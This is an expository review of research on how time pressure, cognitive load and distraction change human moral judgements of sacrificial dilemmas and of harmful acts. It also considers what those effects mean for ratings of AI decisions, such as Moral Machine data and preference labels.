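# How time pressure, distraction and cognitive load affect human ratings of AI moral decisions

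## What raters are asked to judge, and how their conditions can vary

Researchers and AI developers often ask people to judge what an AI system did, or ought to do, when someone will be harmed whichever way it acts. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) used one of the simplest versions of this task. Participants saw two pictures side by side. In one, a self-driving car stays on course and kills a pedestrian; in the other, it swerves and kills its passenger. Participants clicked on the outcome they thought engineers should program into the car. An on-screen timer counted down from five seconds for some of them and from thirty for the rest.

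A *rater* is anyone whose moral judgement someone else records as data, whether a survey volunteer or a paid annotator. *Rater conditions* are the circumstances in which the rater judges, which include the time allowed, competing tasks, interruptions and fatigue. An AI system, such as a self-driving car, faces a *harmful trade-off* when every option open to it harms someone. Few experiments have varied rater conditions while people judged an AI system. Most of the evidence comes from judgements of human beings, and applying it to AI requires assuming that rater conditions affect both kinds of judgement in the same way.

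### The questions

Some studies ask raters what a self-driving car should do. Others ask whether an act is permissible, which is a weaker claim because a rule may allow an act without requiring it. Others describe an act that has already happened and ask how wrong it was, or how much blame the agent deserves. Annotators also compare two outputs of a language model and choose the better one, and developers use the resulting *preference labels* in training.

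In the review *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) classes "should" and "permissible" together as norm judgements, which people typically make about intentional acts not yet carried out. Judgements of wrongness concern intentional acts already done and take the agent's reasons into account. Blame draws on the most information: who caused the harm, whether they did so on purpose, for what reasons, and whether they could have prevented it.

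Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, measured part of this difference in judgements of people. Website volunteers read short stories, including one about Jenny, who welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the heat would reach it, and whether the hand was burned. One group rated how wrong her behaviour was and another rated how much blame she deserved, both on seven-point scales. The outcome accounted for 3% of the variability in average wrongness ratings and 22% in blame ratings. Jenny's belief accounted for 62% and 50%, respectively. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, also describes judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment as giving different weights to the agent's mind and to the result.

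The outcome came in the last line of the example story. A hurried rater who skipped that line would probably give much the same wrongness rating as one who read it, but the blame rating could differ a good deal. Cushman did not test this.

Raters can also judge the same act differently depending on which question they are asked. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) used the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. According to Malle's review, 65% of participants asked whether diverting the train was permissible said it was, and 49% of those asked whether it was morally wrong said it was. If "wrong" were just the opposite of "permissible", the second figure would have been about 35%. A researcher who asked only about permissibility would have reported that most people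 accept the sacrifice, and would have missed the nearly even split on wrongness. Participants mostly explained permissibility by good or bad consequences, and referred more to norms and the agent's state of mind when explaining wrongness.

Not every study finds such a gap. Malle cites O'Hara and colleagues, who in 2010 got very similar ratings for "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy", and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, who in 2017 found no difference in average ratings across five wordings. He suspects that these studies missed the difference because they asked about finished acts and used graded scales even for permissibility, which people tend to treat as yes-or-no. That is plausible, but he admits that the comparison needed to settle it is still missing. Until someone runs it, it is safer to treat "wrong" and "impermissible" as separate measurements.

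The choice of question also affects ratings of AI decisions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, had 195 students rate the same trolley decision, made either by a railway worker or by an AI program. The students blamed the program more than the worker, 44 points against 32 on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of wrongness and permissibility did not reliably differ. So an *agent effect*, a difference in ratings of the same act depending on whether a study attributes it to an AI system or a human, can appear on one question but not another.

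### What the ratings are for: the Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral ratings of AI decisions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers based mainly at MIT opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included children, elderly people, doctors, criminals and pets. Under the heading "What should the self-driving car do?" the user clicked on one of two pictures, and could open a written description of who would die. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. By the time of the paper, the site had gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

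From these the researchers estimated nine preferences, such as sparing more lives over fewer, the young over the old, or people crossing legally over jaywalkers. Each estimate is a difference between two probabilities. For age it was 0.49, meaning that a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, averaged over everything else that varied. However, the paper describes what users were judging in three different ways. The on-screen question uses the word "should", the main text describes users as choosing the outcome they find "preferable", and the methods section calls the result data on "moral acceptability". These descriptions may not be interchangeable, since ratings of "permissible" and "wrong" could differ widely for the same trolley case.

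Awad and colleagues wanted their results to inform policy. They compared them with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid distinctions by age, and warned that policymakers who follow such a rule should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. They did not ask governments to adopt the majority view, and they noted that their users were self-selected. In *Sample Project*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development states a similarly modest aim, to help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with text surveys, says that studies of this type can supply starting values for formal decision models but not a blueprint for cars.

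*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 of the Moral Machine's pairwise choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that settles new dilemmas by aggregating the voters' preferences. More recent papers use the data to evaluate language models. *SimBench* (2025) uses the answers of 492,921 participants in testing how well models simulate human responses, and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) compares models' choices with the human ones on the nine preferences. If the conditions in which people answered biased their choices, these evaluations compare models with biased answers.

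Nobody knows in any detail what those conditions were. The survey was untimed and unsupervised. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that users could stop in the middle and come back later, so they dropped every answer that took more than 120 seconds from their analysis of response times. The site logged how long each answer took, but not whether the user was on a bus or had a film running in another window.

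A quick response may come from a careless rater or an easy question, so response times alone cannot show whether a rater was hurrying. Kim and colleagues used 22,451 judgements by 1,727 users in the United States to fit a model that estimated, for each dilemma, the probability *p* that the user would have the car swerve. They treated a dilemma as more clear-cut the further *p* was from 0.5, and found that users answered clear-cut dilemmas faster than those near 0.5. To find out what hurry does, an experimenter has to impose it on some raters, chosen at random, and not on the others.

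### Time pressure, cognitive load and distraction

A rater has to read the scenario, weigh the options and give a response. Each of the common manipulations can interfere with more than one of these steps, so any result is harder to interpret.

*Time pressure* is a limit on response time short enough to cut deliberation. Experimenters usually create it with a visible countdown and give the comparison group a much longer one or none. They intend to limit deliberation, but a short countdown may cut into reading time first. Cushman, whose study had no countdown, excluded anyone who answered a question in under four seconds, which he considered the minimum time needed to understand and respond. By that estimate, a five-second limit on a written story would leave only one second beyond the minimum. Frank and colleagues used pictures, which need less reading, and introduced the car, the passenger,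 the pedestrian and the rest of the scene before the timed task to help comprehension.

Very tight time limits cause errors even in simple judgements. Malle describes a 2017 experiment by Cameron and colleagues in which people decided whether a word named a morally wrong action. Most could answer in under half a second, but at that speed they flagged 32% of the neutral words as wrong and missed 30% of the wrong ones. When they had 800 milliseconds, the error rates fell to 10% and 12%. People don't form new moral views in a third of a second, so the extra errors are better understood as slips. A rating study with a harsh time limit will also contain some slips, and in a two-option task researchers can't distinguish them from moral choices.

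*Cognitive load* is demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. The standard way to impose it is to give raters a second task, in which they memorize a string of digits or a pattern of dots, judge the scenario, and then reproduce what they memorized. Raters in the comparison group get something easier to remember, or nothing. Because the moral question has no time limit, raters under load can compensate by going more slowly. Load is expected to interfere with weighing outcomes, because comparing two outcomes means keeping both in mind. But if the digits appear before the story, raters also read under load and may take in less of it.

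*Distraction* is attention drawn away from the rating task by something the experimenter need not have assigned, such as a message or a second screen. To study it under controlled conditions, an experimenter can interrupt raters partway through with a notification or an unrelated question, then let them return. An interruption is temporary, unlike a digit string, which occupies the rater throughout. It is most likely to impair reading and memory of what was read, since raters may lose their place, skip a line or forget a number by the time they return. It can also affect the response if the rater comes back and clicks just to finish. Moral Machine users who left and came back were perhaps distracted in this sense, though some may have stopped to think.

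### Dual-process theory and its prediction

Slips and misreadings would mostly add noise. *Dual-process theory*, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed in the early 2000s, gives the reason to expect a shift in one direction. It holds that moral judgements come from fast intuitive processes and slower controlled ones, and that the two can favour different answers.

Researchers test it with *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming one or a few people would save more. Endorsing the option with the least total harm counts as a *utilitarian response*. Rejecting the harmful act because it breaks a moral rule, even though it would reduce the total harm, counts as a *deontological response*. Both labels describe only the answer, so a rater can give a utilitarian response without reasoning that way. The car scenario with one pedestrian and one passenger is not a sacrificial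 dilemma, because one person dies either way, and Frank and colleagues accept that it cannot distinguish the two kinds of response. A version with a second passenger could distinguish them.

The prediction assumes that the thought of killing someone sets off a quick, effortless negative emotional reaction against the act. Seeing that the act would nevertheless leave fewer people dead takes controlled thought, because the rater has to keep the numbers in mind, compare the outcomes, and let the comparison override the reaction. Controlled thought needs time and working memory, while the emotional reaction needs little of either. A countdown limits the time and a digit task occupies working memory, so raters under time pressure or load should give fewer utilitarian responses than raters under neither.

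The theory predicts the drop only when the emotional reaction is strong enough to need overriding. Zhang and colleagues, summarising the theory, contrast diverting a trolley with a switch, which provokes little reaction, with pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, which provokes a strong one. The prediction therefore applies most strongly to cases like the footbridge. Theorists disagree about timing. On a serial account, the intuitive answer comes first and deliberation may follow, so a short enough deadline prevents deliberation from starting. On a parallel account, both begin together, and pressure or load leaves deliberation too weak to override the intuitive response. The expected change is in the same direction on both accounts.

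Greene's group developed the theory using dilemmas in which a person acts. Frank and colleagues applied it to machines, predicting that raters with time to deliberate would want cars programmed to save the most lives, while raters answering intuitively would sacrifice the passengers.

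## Load and time pressure in sacrificial dilemmas, from the 2008 experiment to the pooled evidence

In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008), Greene, Morelli and colleagues tested what dual-process theory predicts about cognitive load. Quinlan and Cohen describe the procedure in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025). The text of a dilemma scrolled across the screen one character at a time while single digits streamed beneath it. Participants pressed a key to say whether they endorsed a harmful act that would save more people, such as pushing the man off the footbridge. In the load condition, they also watched the digits and pressed a different key whenever a 5 appeared. The agent in the dilemmas was human, as in every experiment in this section.

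Greene's group expected cognitive load to make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both. Load slowed these answers by an average of about 0.75 seconds among the 82 participants, according to *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016). Load had no measurable effect on the speed of deontological answers or on the share of answers that were utilitarian.

Someone who says yes after nine seconds instead of eight has endorsed the same act, and a dataset of moral ratings records the same answer. The delay suggests that watching for the digit 5 interfered with something these raters did before saying yes, and that they compensated by taking longer. Adding a deadline to the digit task might have stopped some of them from reaching a yes, but the experiment did not combine the two.

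Response times are also hard to interpret by themselves. Tinghög and colleagues discuss work by Baron and others, who found that deontological answers come faster than utilitarian ones in cases like the footbridge, but the gap disappears in dilemmas where the two answers are equally common. Rare answers tend to be slow, and few people endorse pushing the man, which could explain why utilitarian answers take longer in general. It doesn't explain so easily why load slows them further, so the 2008 result is better evidence for the theory than a plain comparison of speeds.

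### The 2025 critique

Quinlan and Cohen object to an earlier step, the labelling of answers. Researchers call "push" utilitarian and "don't push" deontological, then treat the share of people who gave each answer as the share who reasoned that way. This works only if raters use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes a mistake in applying it. If half of a sample would divert the trolley, that half may have weighed the outcomes while the other half followed a rule. But everyone may instead have guessed, or tried to minimize deaths and got it wrong half the time.

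Quinlan and Cohen also complain that the theory never specifies how the two processes compete. If the faster process always won, utilitarian answers would be very rare. If people wait for both processes to finish, then load, by slowing the controlled one, ought to delay both kinds of answer, but in the 2008 experiment it delayed only utilitarian answers. A researcher who finds no effect of load can always suggest that the dilemma didn't provoke enough emotion. They conclude that nobody can falsify the theory.

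In 2001, Greene's group reported that people were especially slow to approve of direct physical harm. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that this result came from a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved. Greene accepted most of the criticism and shifted the emphasis from types of dilemma to types of judgement, citing the load experiment in support. Quinlan and Cohen regard this as changing the claim after it was challenged.

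The theory is loose, as its critics say, but it is still falsifiable. It predicts that fewer people will endorse the sacrifice under cognitive load or time pressure, at least in dilemmas that divide opinion and involve direct physical harm. Enough experiments have now tested that prediction to show whether it fails.

Someone who collects moral ratings can also set part of the critique aside, because they can find out whether time pressure or cognitive load changes raters' answers without knowing what reasoning produced them. Quinlan and Cohen themselves suggest calling the answers "Option A" and "Option B". The critique matters much more for methods that try to infer motives from answers.

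### Process dissociation

A rater who refuses to push the man may be strongly averse to killing, or may not care much how many people die. A single yes-or-no question can't separate these explanations. In 2013, Conway and Gawronski proposed a way to separate them called *process dissociation*, which Rehren (2024) explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*. Raters judge ordinary sacrificial dilemmas together with *congruent* ones, in which the harmful act would cause more harm than it prevents. Concern for outcomes favours yes in a sacrificial dilemma and no in a congruent one, while aversion to causing harm favours no in both.

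The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, aversion to causing harm decides it with probability *D*, and the rater says no. When neither decides it, the rater says yes. The chances of a no are then:

P(no | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(no | sacrificial) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U, and D follows:

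U = P(no | congruent) − P(no | sacrificial)

D = P(no | sacrificial) ÷ (1 − U)

The figures below are invented. Suppose that raters under no load say no in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 40% of sacrificial ones. Then U is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and D is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Suppose also that raters under load say no in 50% of sacrificial dilemmas, so that utilitarian responses fall from 60% to 50%. Two different changes could produce that fall, and only responses to the congruent dilemmas can show which one occurred.

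| Situation | No, congruent | No, sacrificial | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Load weakens concern for outcomes | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Load strengthens aversion to causing harm | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Load makes a fifth of raters guess | 74% | 42% | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Dual-process theory predicts that load will lower U. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, cite an experiment in which participants memorizing a string of digits had a lower U and gave fewer utilitarian answers by the ordinary count.

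The support weakens when more studies are pooled. Rehren combined 12 studies, with 2,577 participants, that used process dissociation along with load, time limits or related manipulations. He measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, with positive values for effects in the direction the theory predicts. For U, *g* was 0.11, a small effect in the predicted direction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, so the true effect could be zero.

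Even a clear drop in U would be ambiguous, as the last row of the table shows. A rater who guesses says no half the time to both sorts of dilemma, which gives a U of zero. If load makes a fifth of the raters guess, U for the whole group falls from 0.40 to 0.32 even though nobody cares less about outcomes. Quinlan and Cohen make the general point that the method does not allow for mistakes, because it counts every unexpected answer as a sign that the inclination was missing. Load can plausibly make people careless, so researchers need a separate check that participants understood what they read before they can interpret a lower U.

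### Do people who refuse the sacrifice notice the case for it?

In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) wanted to know whether people who give a deontological answer have considered the greater number of lives at all. If recognising the importance of those lives takes deliberation, cognitive load should prevent that recognition.

The three online studies used the same basic procedure. Participants read the background to a dilemma, then saw a pattern of dots that they had to remember while they read what could be done and gave their answer. The high-load group saw five dots scattered over a four-by-four grid, and the low-load group saw four dots in a line. At the end, participants picked the pattern they had seen from four options. Showing the dots after the background reduced how much they had to read under load, without letting them make up their minds before the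 load began.

Each person judged two conflict dilemmas, in which the act would kill fewer people than it saved, and two no-conflict dilemmas with the numbers reversed. In a no-conflict dilemma, concern for outcomes and aversion to killing are both reasons to refuse.

In Study 1, Białek and De Neys asked participants "Would you...?" questions, such as whether they would pull the lever. They excluded people who had remembered the dots badly, which left 191 participants. Averaged over the four conflict dilemmas, 87% of answers were utilitarian under low load and 74% under high load. The drop was also reliable when everyone was included, so the exclusions didn't cause it.

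The size of the drop depended heavily on the dilemma. Utilitarian answers fell from 93% to 68% for blowing up a tour guide stuck in the mouth of a cave, and from 84% to 63% for steering one airliner clear of a missile that would then hit another. They stayed at 86% for the trolley dilemma and went from 80% to 78% for poisonous fumes in a hospital. An analysis that treated the dilemmas rather than the people as the sample found no reliable effect of load (p = 0.075), though with only four dilemmas it had little chance of finding one. The 13-point drop is therefore not a reliable guide to what would happen with other dilemmas.

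Study 2 used the same dilemmas but asked whether the act was morally acceptable. This time utilitarian answers rose under load, from 61% to 72%, though the difference was not reliable in the main analysis, which compared participants. In Study 3, which also asked about acceptability, the figures were 71% and 73%. Białek and De Neys suggest that judging whether an act is acceptable may not take the effort that deciding to act does. The change of question is a plausible explanation for the different results, since wording affects moral ratings in other ways, but they also changed recruitment platforms after Study 1, which could have contributed.

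Białek and De Neys were mainly interested in how confident people felt. In Study 1, participants who refused the sacrifice were about 12% less confident in conflict dilemmas than in no-conflict ones, a gap of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. Load did not change the gap. The same happened in Study 2 and in Study 3, where participants rated how difficult and conflicted the decision felt. When the three studies were combined, with 458 people in the analysis, the data were more than 30 times as likely under a model in which load did not affect this sensitivity to conflict as under one in which it did.

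So people who refused the sacrifice seemed to notice the case for it, and to notice it just as much when their working memory was occupied. A serial account, in which deliberation comes after intuition, can't easily explain that. A parallel account explains their doubt but implies that load should reduce it. Białek and De Neys therefore proposed a *hybrid model*, in which a deontological intuition and a utilitarian one both arise quickly and without effort. In later versions, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, the stronger intuition supplies the first answer, and deliberation is more likely to overturn it when the two intuitions are close in strength.

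Quinlan and Cohen summarise work that fits this, in which participants gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. About 74% of the pairs were utilitarian both times and only about 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian, so most people who ended with a utilitarian answer had started with one.

The confidence results depend on the dots task having blocked deliberation. Białek and De Neys cite earlier experiments on logic and probability in which it did. But in their own Studies 2 and 3, the dots had no reliable effect on people's answers, so participants may still have had enough capacity to deliberate. A rater under cognitive load may also notice the five deaths and feel uneasy about them, but still give them less weight.

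### Action, omission and family members

Zheng and colleagues used the same four dilemmas, dot task and "Would you...?" question, and got the opposite result. They tested university students and analysed data from 97 of them. In the usual version of the trolley dilemma, the student decides whether to divert the trolley. In a new version, a friend is about to divert it and the student decides whether to stop the friend, so doing nothing is the utilitarian response.

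When the utilitarian response required action, students gave it 71% of the time under high load and 57% under low load. When it required only standing by, the figures were 70% and 75%, which did not reliably differ. Zheng and colleagues explain the rise by arguing that people about to cause a death are reluctant because they think about their responsibility for it. Thinking about this takes effort, so load interrupts it and weakens the reluctance. Someone who only lets a friend act has less responsibility to think about, so load should affect their answer less.

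Under load, students said yes more often to diverting the trolley, where yes was the utilitarian answer, and, if anything, more often to stopping the friend, where yes was the deontological answer. A simpler explanation is that load made them readier to intervene, or just to press "yes", without changing how they weighed five lives against one. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which load changed people's general readiness to act but not their sensitivity to consequences. A study that uses only dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is yes can't separate these possibilities.

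A second experiment, with 98 students in the analysis, put a relative of the participant among those to be sacrificed and gave the participant a role, such as commander of a military base or security guard at a hospital. Students under high load sacrificed the relative for the larger group in 50% of cases, compared with 34% under low load. The difference appeared when students had the role of railway employee or security guard, but not commander or expedition leader, perhaps because the latter two roles already carry an obvious duty to the group.

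Zheng and colleagues take both experiments as support for the hybrid model, but that model can accommodate a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which intuition is assumed to be stronger in a given dilemma. Quinlan and Cohen's complaint about flexible theories applies here too, unless researchers measure the strength of each intuition beforehand. The safer conclusion is that, with the same dilemmas, memory task and form of question, load lowered utilitarian answers by 13 percentage points among adults in an online study and raised them by 14 among students.

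### Larger samples and a time limit

Several early experiments on time pressure had supported the theory. Suter and Hertwig, for instance, reported in 2011 that time pressure led to more deontological answers in dilemmas like the footbridge, but their experiment had only 67 participants. Tinghög and colleagues tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged whether the act in each of four dilemmas was morally right. The time-pressure group had to answer within 35 seconds, with a timer on the screen, and the delay group had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

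A separate experiment on load tested 311 Swedish students. In its first round, participants in the load group watched a silent video while trying to ignore words on the screen, then judged the dilemmas. This task tires people beforehand more than it occupies them during the judgement. The second round added a seven-digit number to remember while answering.

The table gives the percentage of utilitarian judgements. The lifeboat dilemma has two figures under load because its wording changed between rounds. In the first version, the person thrown overboard was going to die anyway.

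| Dilemma | Time pressure (n = 543) | Delay (n = 559) | Load (n = 143) | Control (n = 168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66 | 59 | 67 | 72 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Hospital fumes | 59 | 55 | 69 | 80 |
| Lifeboat | 46 | 51 | 73, then 23 | 70, then 18 |
| All dilemmas | 48.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 50.7 |

Neither time pressure nor load made a statistically significant difference overall. Time pressure moved answers slightly away from what dual-process theory predicts, and load moved them slightly towards it. People in a hurry were more willing to push the man in the footbridge dilemma, which is the hardest result to explain under the theory because its prediction applies most strongly there.

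Some of the difference between the hurried and delayed groups could come from poor reading. The footbridge text runs to about 120 words, which would take someone reading at 240 words a minute about 30 of the 35 seconds. Raters who ran short of time and guessed would pull the utilitarian share towards 50%, and the footbridge share did rise from 15% to 25%. But guessing would have lowered the switch share from 59%, and it rose to 66%, so guessing can't explain both changes. No group answered at its own pace, so it is also unclear how much of each difference came from hurrying one group and how much from making the other wait.

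Tinghög and colleagues checked their 35-second time limit with a different task, a choice between two bowls of jellybeans in which the tempting answer is wrong. Under time pressure, 33.8% of participants chose wrongly, compared with 18.3% after a delay. But the jellybean task had a seven-second limit, so the result shows that hurrying people can make them less reflective, without showing that 35 seconds was short enough to do so.

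Quinlan and Cohen argue that low statistical power can't explain these null results because there were over 1,400 participants. That is fair for the time-pressure experiment, which had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. In the load experiment, the effect had to be 0.32 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The drop of 4.7 percentage points under load could be noise or a real effect that a sample of 311 was too small to confirm.

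### The 2024 meta-analysis

Rehren pooled the literature to try to settle the matter. He included English-language studies with adult participants that measured moral judgements about sacrificial dilemmas. He defined moral judgements as judgements about what a person should do, including whether an act is wrong, permissible, appropriate or acceptable. He excluded studies that asked for a hypothetical choice ("Would you push the button?"), a preferred outcome, or a judgement about oneself.

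These rules exclude Białek and De Neys's Study 1, where utilitarian answers fell under load, and keep their Studies 2 and 3, where utilitarian answers did not fall. The rules would also exclude the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, where utilitarian answers rose, so the exclusions don't favour one side.

Studies qualified if they used at least one of four manipulations: cognitive load, time restriction, ego depletion or induction. Time restriction included enforced delays as well as deadlines. *Ego depletion* means tiring or stressing people, for example by keeping them awake or giving them a draining task first. *Induction* means steering people towards careful thought or gut feeling, through instructions or warm-up problems that reward reflection.

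Rehren found 48 articles reporting 72 studies. He could not calculate an effect size for four of the studies, none of which reported a significant effect. That left 44 articles and 68 studies, with 14,003 participants and 109 effect sizes.

The pooled effect was *g* = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If 50% of raters would endorse a sacrifice without load or time pressure, an effect of that size would lower the figure to 47 or 48%, and an effect at the top of the interval would lower it to about 45%.

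Rehren pooled the effects of each of the four manipulations separately, and none was reliably different from zero. Time restriction supplied 33 of the effect sizes, induction 22, load 21 and depletion 17. The other 16 came from studies that combined manipulations, such as a deadline with an instruction to answer quickly. Their pooled effect did differ from zero, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts (*g* = −0.09, interval from −0.18 to 0.00). Combined manipulations should hinder or help deliberation more than a single one, so this result is hard to attribute to weak methods.

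Greene's group had recommended testing the theory only on dilemmas that involve direct physical harm and divide opinion. In studies that used only such dilemmas, the effect was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14). Studies that included a check that the manipulation worked gave slightly more support to the theory, at 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), but were not reliably different from the rest. The effect was 0.15 in student samples, larger than in samples of online workers or other people. Dual-process theory does not explain that difference, and with so many subgroups to compare, a few are likely to stand out by chance.

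The results also varied far more than chance would produce. Rehren attributed 2.2% of the total variation to differences between studies and 80.9% to differences between effect sizes from the same study. We would expect this if results depend more on the dilemma than on the laboratory, and the four dilemmas in Tinghög and colleagues' study and those in Białek and De Neys's both show the pattern. But many studies contributed only one effect size, so the two kinds of variation may be hard to separate cleanly.

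Publication bias probably inflates even the small average. Results from small studies vary widely, so some should come out strongly against the theory by chance. Rehren found almost no published ones that did, and Egger's regression, a standard test for this kind of gap, was significant. He then tried two corrections. *Trim-and-fill*, which adds imaginary studies until the results are spread symmetrically, added 17 and reduced the effect to −0.02 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.05). *PET-PEESE*, which uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, gave −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02). Because PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect, Rehren interprets this as a sign of no effect rather than a reversed one. The 12 effect sizes from theses and other work outside peer review were consistent with this, averaging −0.05, compared with 0.08 for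 the peer-reviewed studies.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the studies are poor. Many were small, few were preregistered, and 43.5% reported no check that the manipulation had worked. Rehren accepts all of this, but points out that the same studies make up much of the evidence for the theory, so discounting them would also remove much of its support.

Given the pooled result, researchers collecting ratings of anyone's conduct have no good reason to assume that hurried or preoccupied raters lean towards deontological answers, and so no basis for adjusting those ratings in the utilitarian direction. Averaged over many sacrificial dilemmas, the shift is probably no more than a few percentage points, and its direction is uncertain. The shift could be larger in a survey that uses only one or two dilemmas, because individual dilemmas can change by as much as the ten points Tinghög and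 colleagues found for the footbridge.

The result covers only judgements of whether a human act is right or acceptable, and in many of these dilemmas the human is "you", the reader. But someone rating an AI system is judging another agent, often after the event. An annotator who picks the better of two outputs is stating a preference, which Rehren's rules exclude.

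## Judging someone else's act under load: intention, outcome and punishment

In some experiments, people judge an act that somebody else has already carried out, as raters of AI systems often do. Participants learn from a story, cartoon or game what the agent did, and then condemn or punish the agent. The agents were people, or computer-run players shown as photographs of people, so these experiments did not measure judgements of AI. They are still closer to the rater's task than dilemmas in which participants must choose what to do, because participants can consider both the agent's intention and the outcome.

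A verdict based on intention can differ from one based on outcome. Cushman describes two drivers, Hal, who hits a tree, and Peter, who kills a girl. He finds it tempting to punish them equally, but a $250 ticket seems too little for killing a girl, and 2.5 to 15 years in prison seems too much for hitting a tree. Similarly, two self-driving cars could make the same bad decision, but only one might hit someone.

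### An accident and a failed attempt

Moral psychologists often use a story about Grace, who gives a friend a substance that is either sugar or poison. In one version, she mistakes poison for sugar and kills her friend by accident. In another, she tries to kill her friend but fails because the substance she thinks is poison is sugar.

Suppose a rater scores how wrong Grace's act was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), using this rule:

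rating = 1 + 6 × [w × I + (1 − w) × O]

I is 1 if Grace meant to kill and 0 if she didn't. O is 1 if the friend died and 0 if not. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rating that depends on intention. The rule is a simplification, and the weights in the table are invented.

| Grace believed | It was | Friend | Mostly intention (w = 5/6) | Both equally (w = 1/2) | Outcome only (w = 0) |
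|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Sugar | Lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sugar | Poison | Dies | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Poison | Sugar | Lives | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Poison | Poison | Dies | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A rater who ignores intention gives the accident the highest possible score and the failed poisoning the lowest, the same score as serving real sugar in good faith. The accident and the failed poisoning average 4 in every column, so a researcher who looked only at the mean rating across a balanced set of stories would find no effect of load, even if load had stopped raters from considering intention at all.

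### The shift from intention to outcome

Buon and colleagues (2013), in *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, showed adults animated cartoons that included an agent who harmed someone by accident. Adults usually judge such an agent leniently, but participants who had to do a difficult second task at the same time judged her harshly. They gave more weight to her part in causing the harm than to her harmless intention.

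Load did not impair participants' detection of intentions any more than their detection of who caused the harm. This counts against the explanation that they were too busy to notice that the harm was an accident. Buon and colleagues concluded that moral evaluation has two components, who caused the harm and what that person intended. They considered the causal component more intuitive and thought that fully combining the two takes central cognitive resources.

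Young children also judge largely by outcomes and give intention more weight as they grow up. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that children first take intention into account when judging how naughty someone was, and that this later constrains how much punishment they think the person deserves. The change also develops differently for accidental harm and attempted harm.

In *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent-Based Moral Judgment*, Martin, Buon and Cushman (2021) tested whether load reverses the shift in moral judgement that occurs during childhood. Under load, adults rated accidental harm as more wrong but not as deserving more punishment, and their judgements of attempted harm did not change. Martin and colleagues concluded that the change under load has all the signature properties of the childhood shift, in reverse.

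The two-component account explains this pattern better than the simple rule above, which can't produce it because lowering w raises the accident's rating and lowers the attempt's by the same amount. On this account, seeing that Grace caused a death prompts quick condemnation, and considering her innocent belief softens it but takes effort. Load leaves the condemnation in place and prevents some of the softening. After a failed attempt there is no death to condemn, so even a preoccupied rater has to judge by the intention. If this is right, load makes ratings harsher on average because it makes ratings of accidents harsher. Load may affect punishment less because adults already base punishment partly on outcomes, so there is less leniency for it to reduce.

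Schwartz, Djeriouat and Trémolière (2023), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Third-Party Moral Judgment of Harm Transgressions*, had participants judge each agent twice, first under both time pressure and load and then at their own pace. In the second judgement, participants were less harsh towards people who had caused harm by accident, which agrees with Martin and colleagues. But they rated people who had meant harm, including those whose attempts had failed, as more wrong and assigned them more punishment. This seems to fit the simple rule better, in which load weakens the effect of intention in both directions. The unhurried judgement always came second, though, so some of the change could come from considering the same case again.

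*I think, therefore I forgive* provides evidence against any shift. Its second set of studies taxed participants' resources with a dot-matrix memory task, time pressure and reminders of death while they judged harmful behaviour. None of these changed how severely people judged accidental harm. One possible reason is that holding a pattern of dots in memory demands less than a continuous second task. Memorising dots also didn't change judgements of what was acceptable in Białek and De Neys's work. The effect may also be small, or appear only with some materials.

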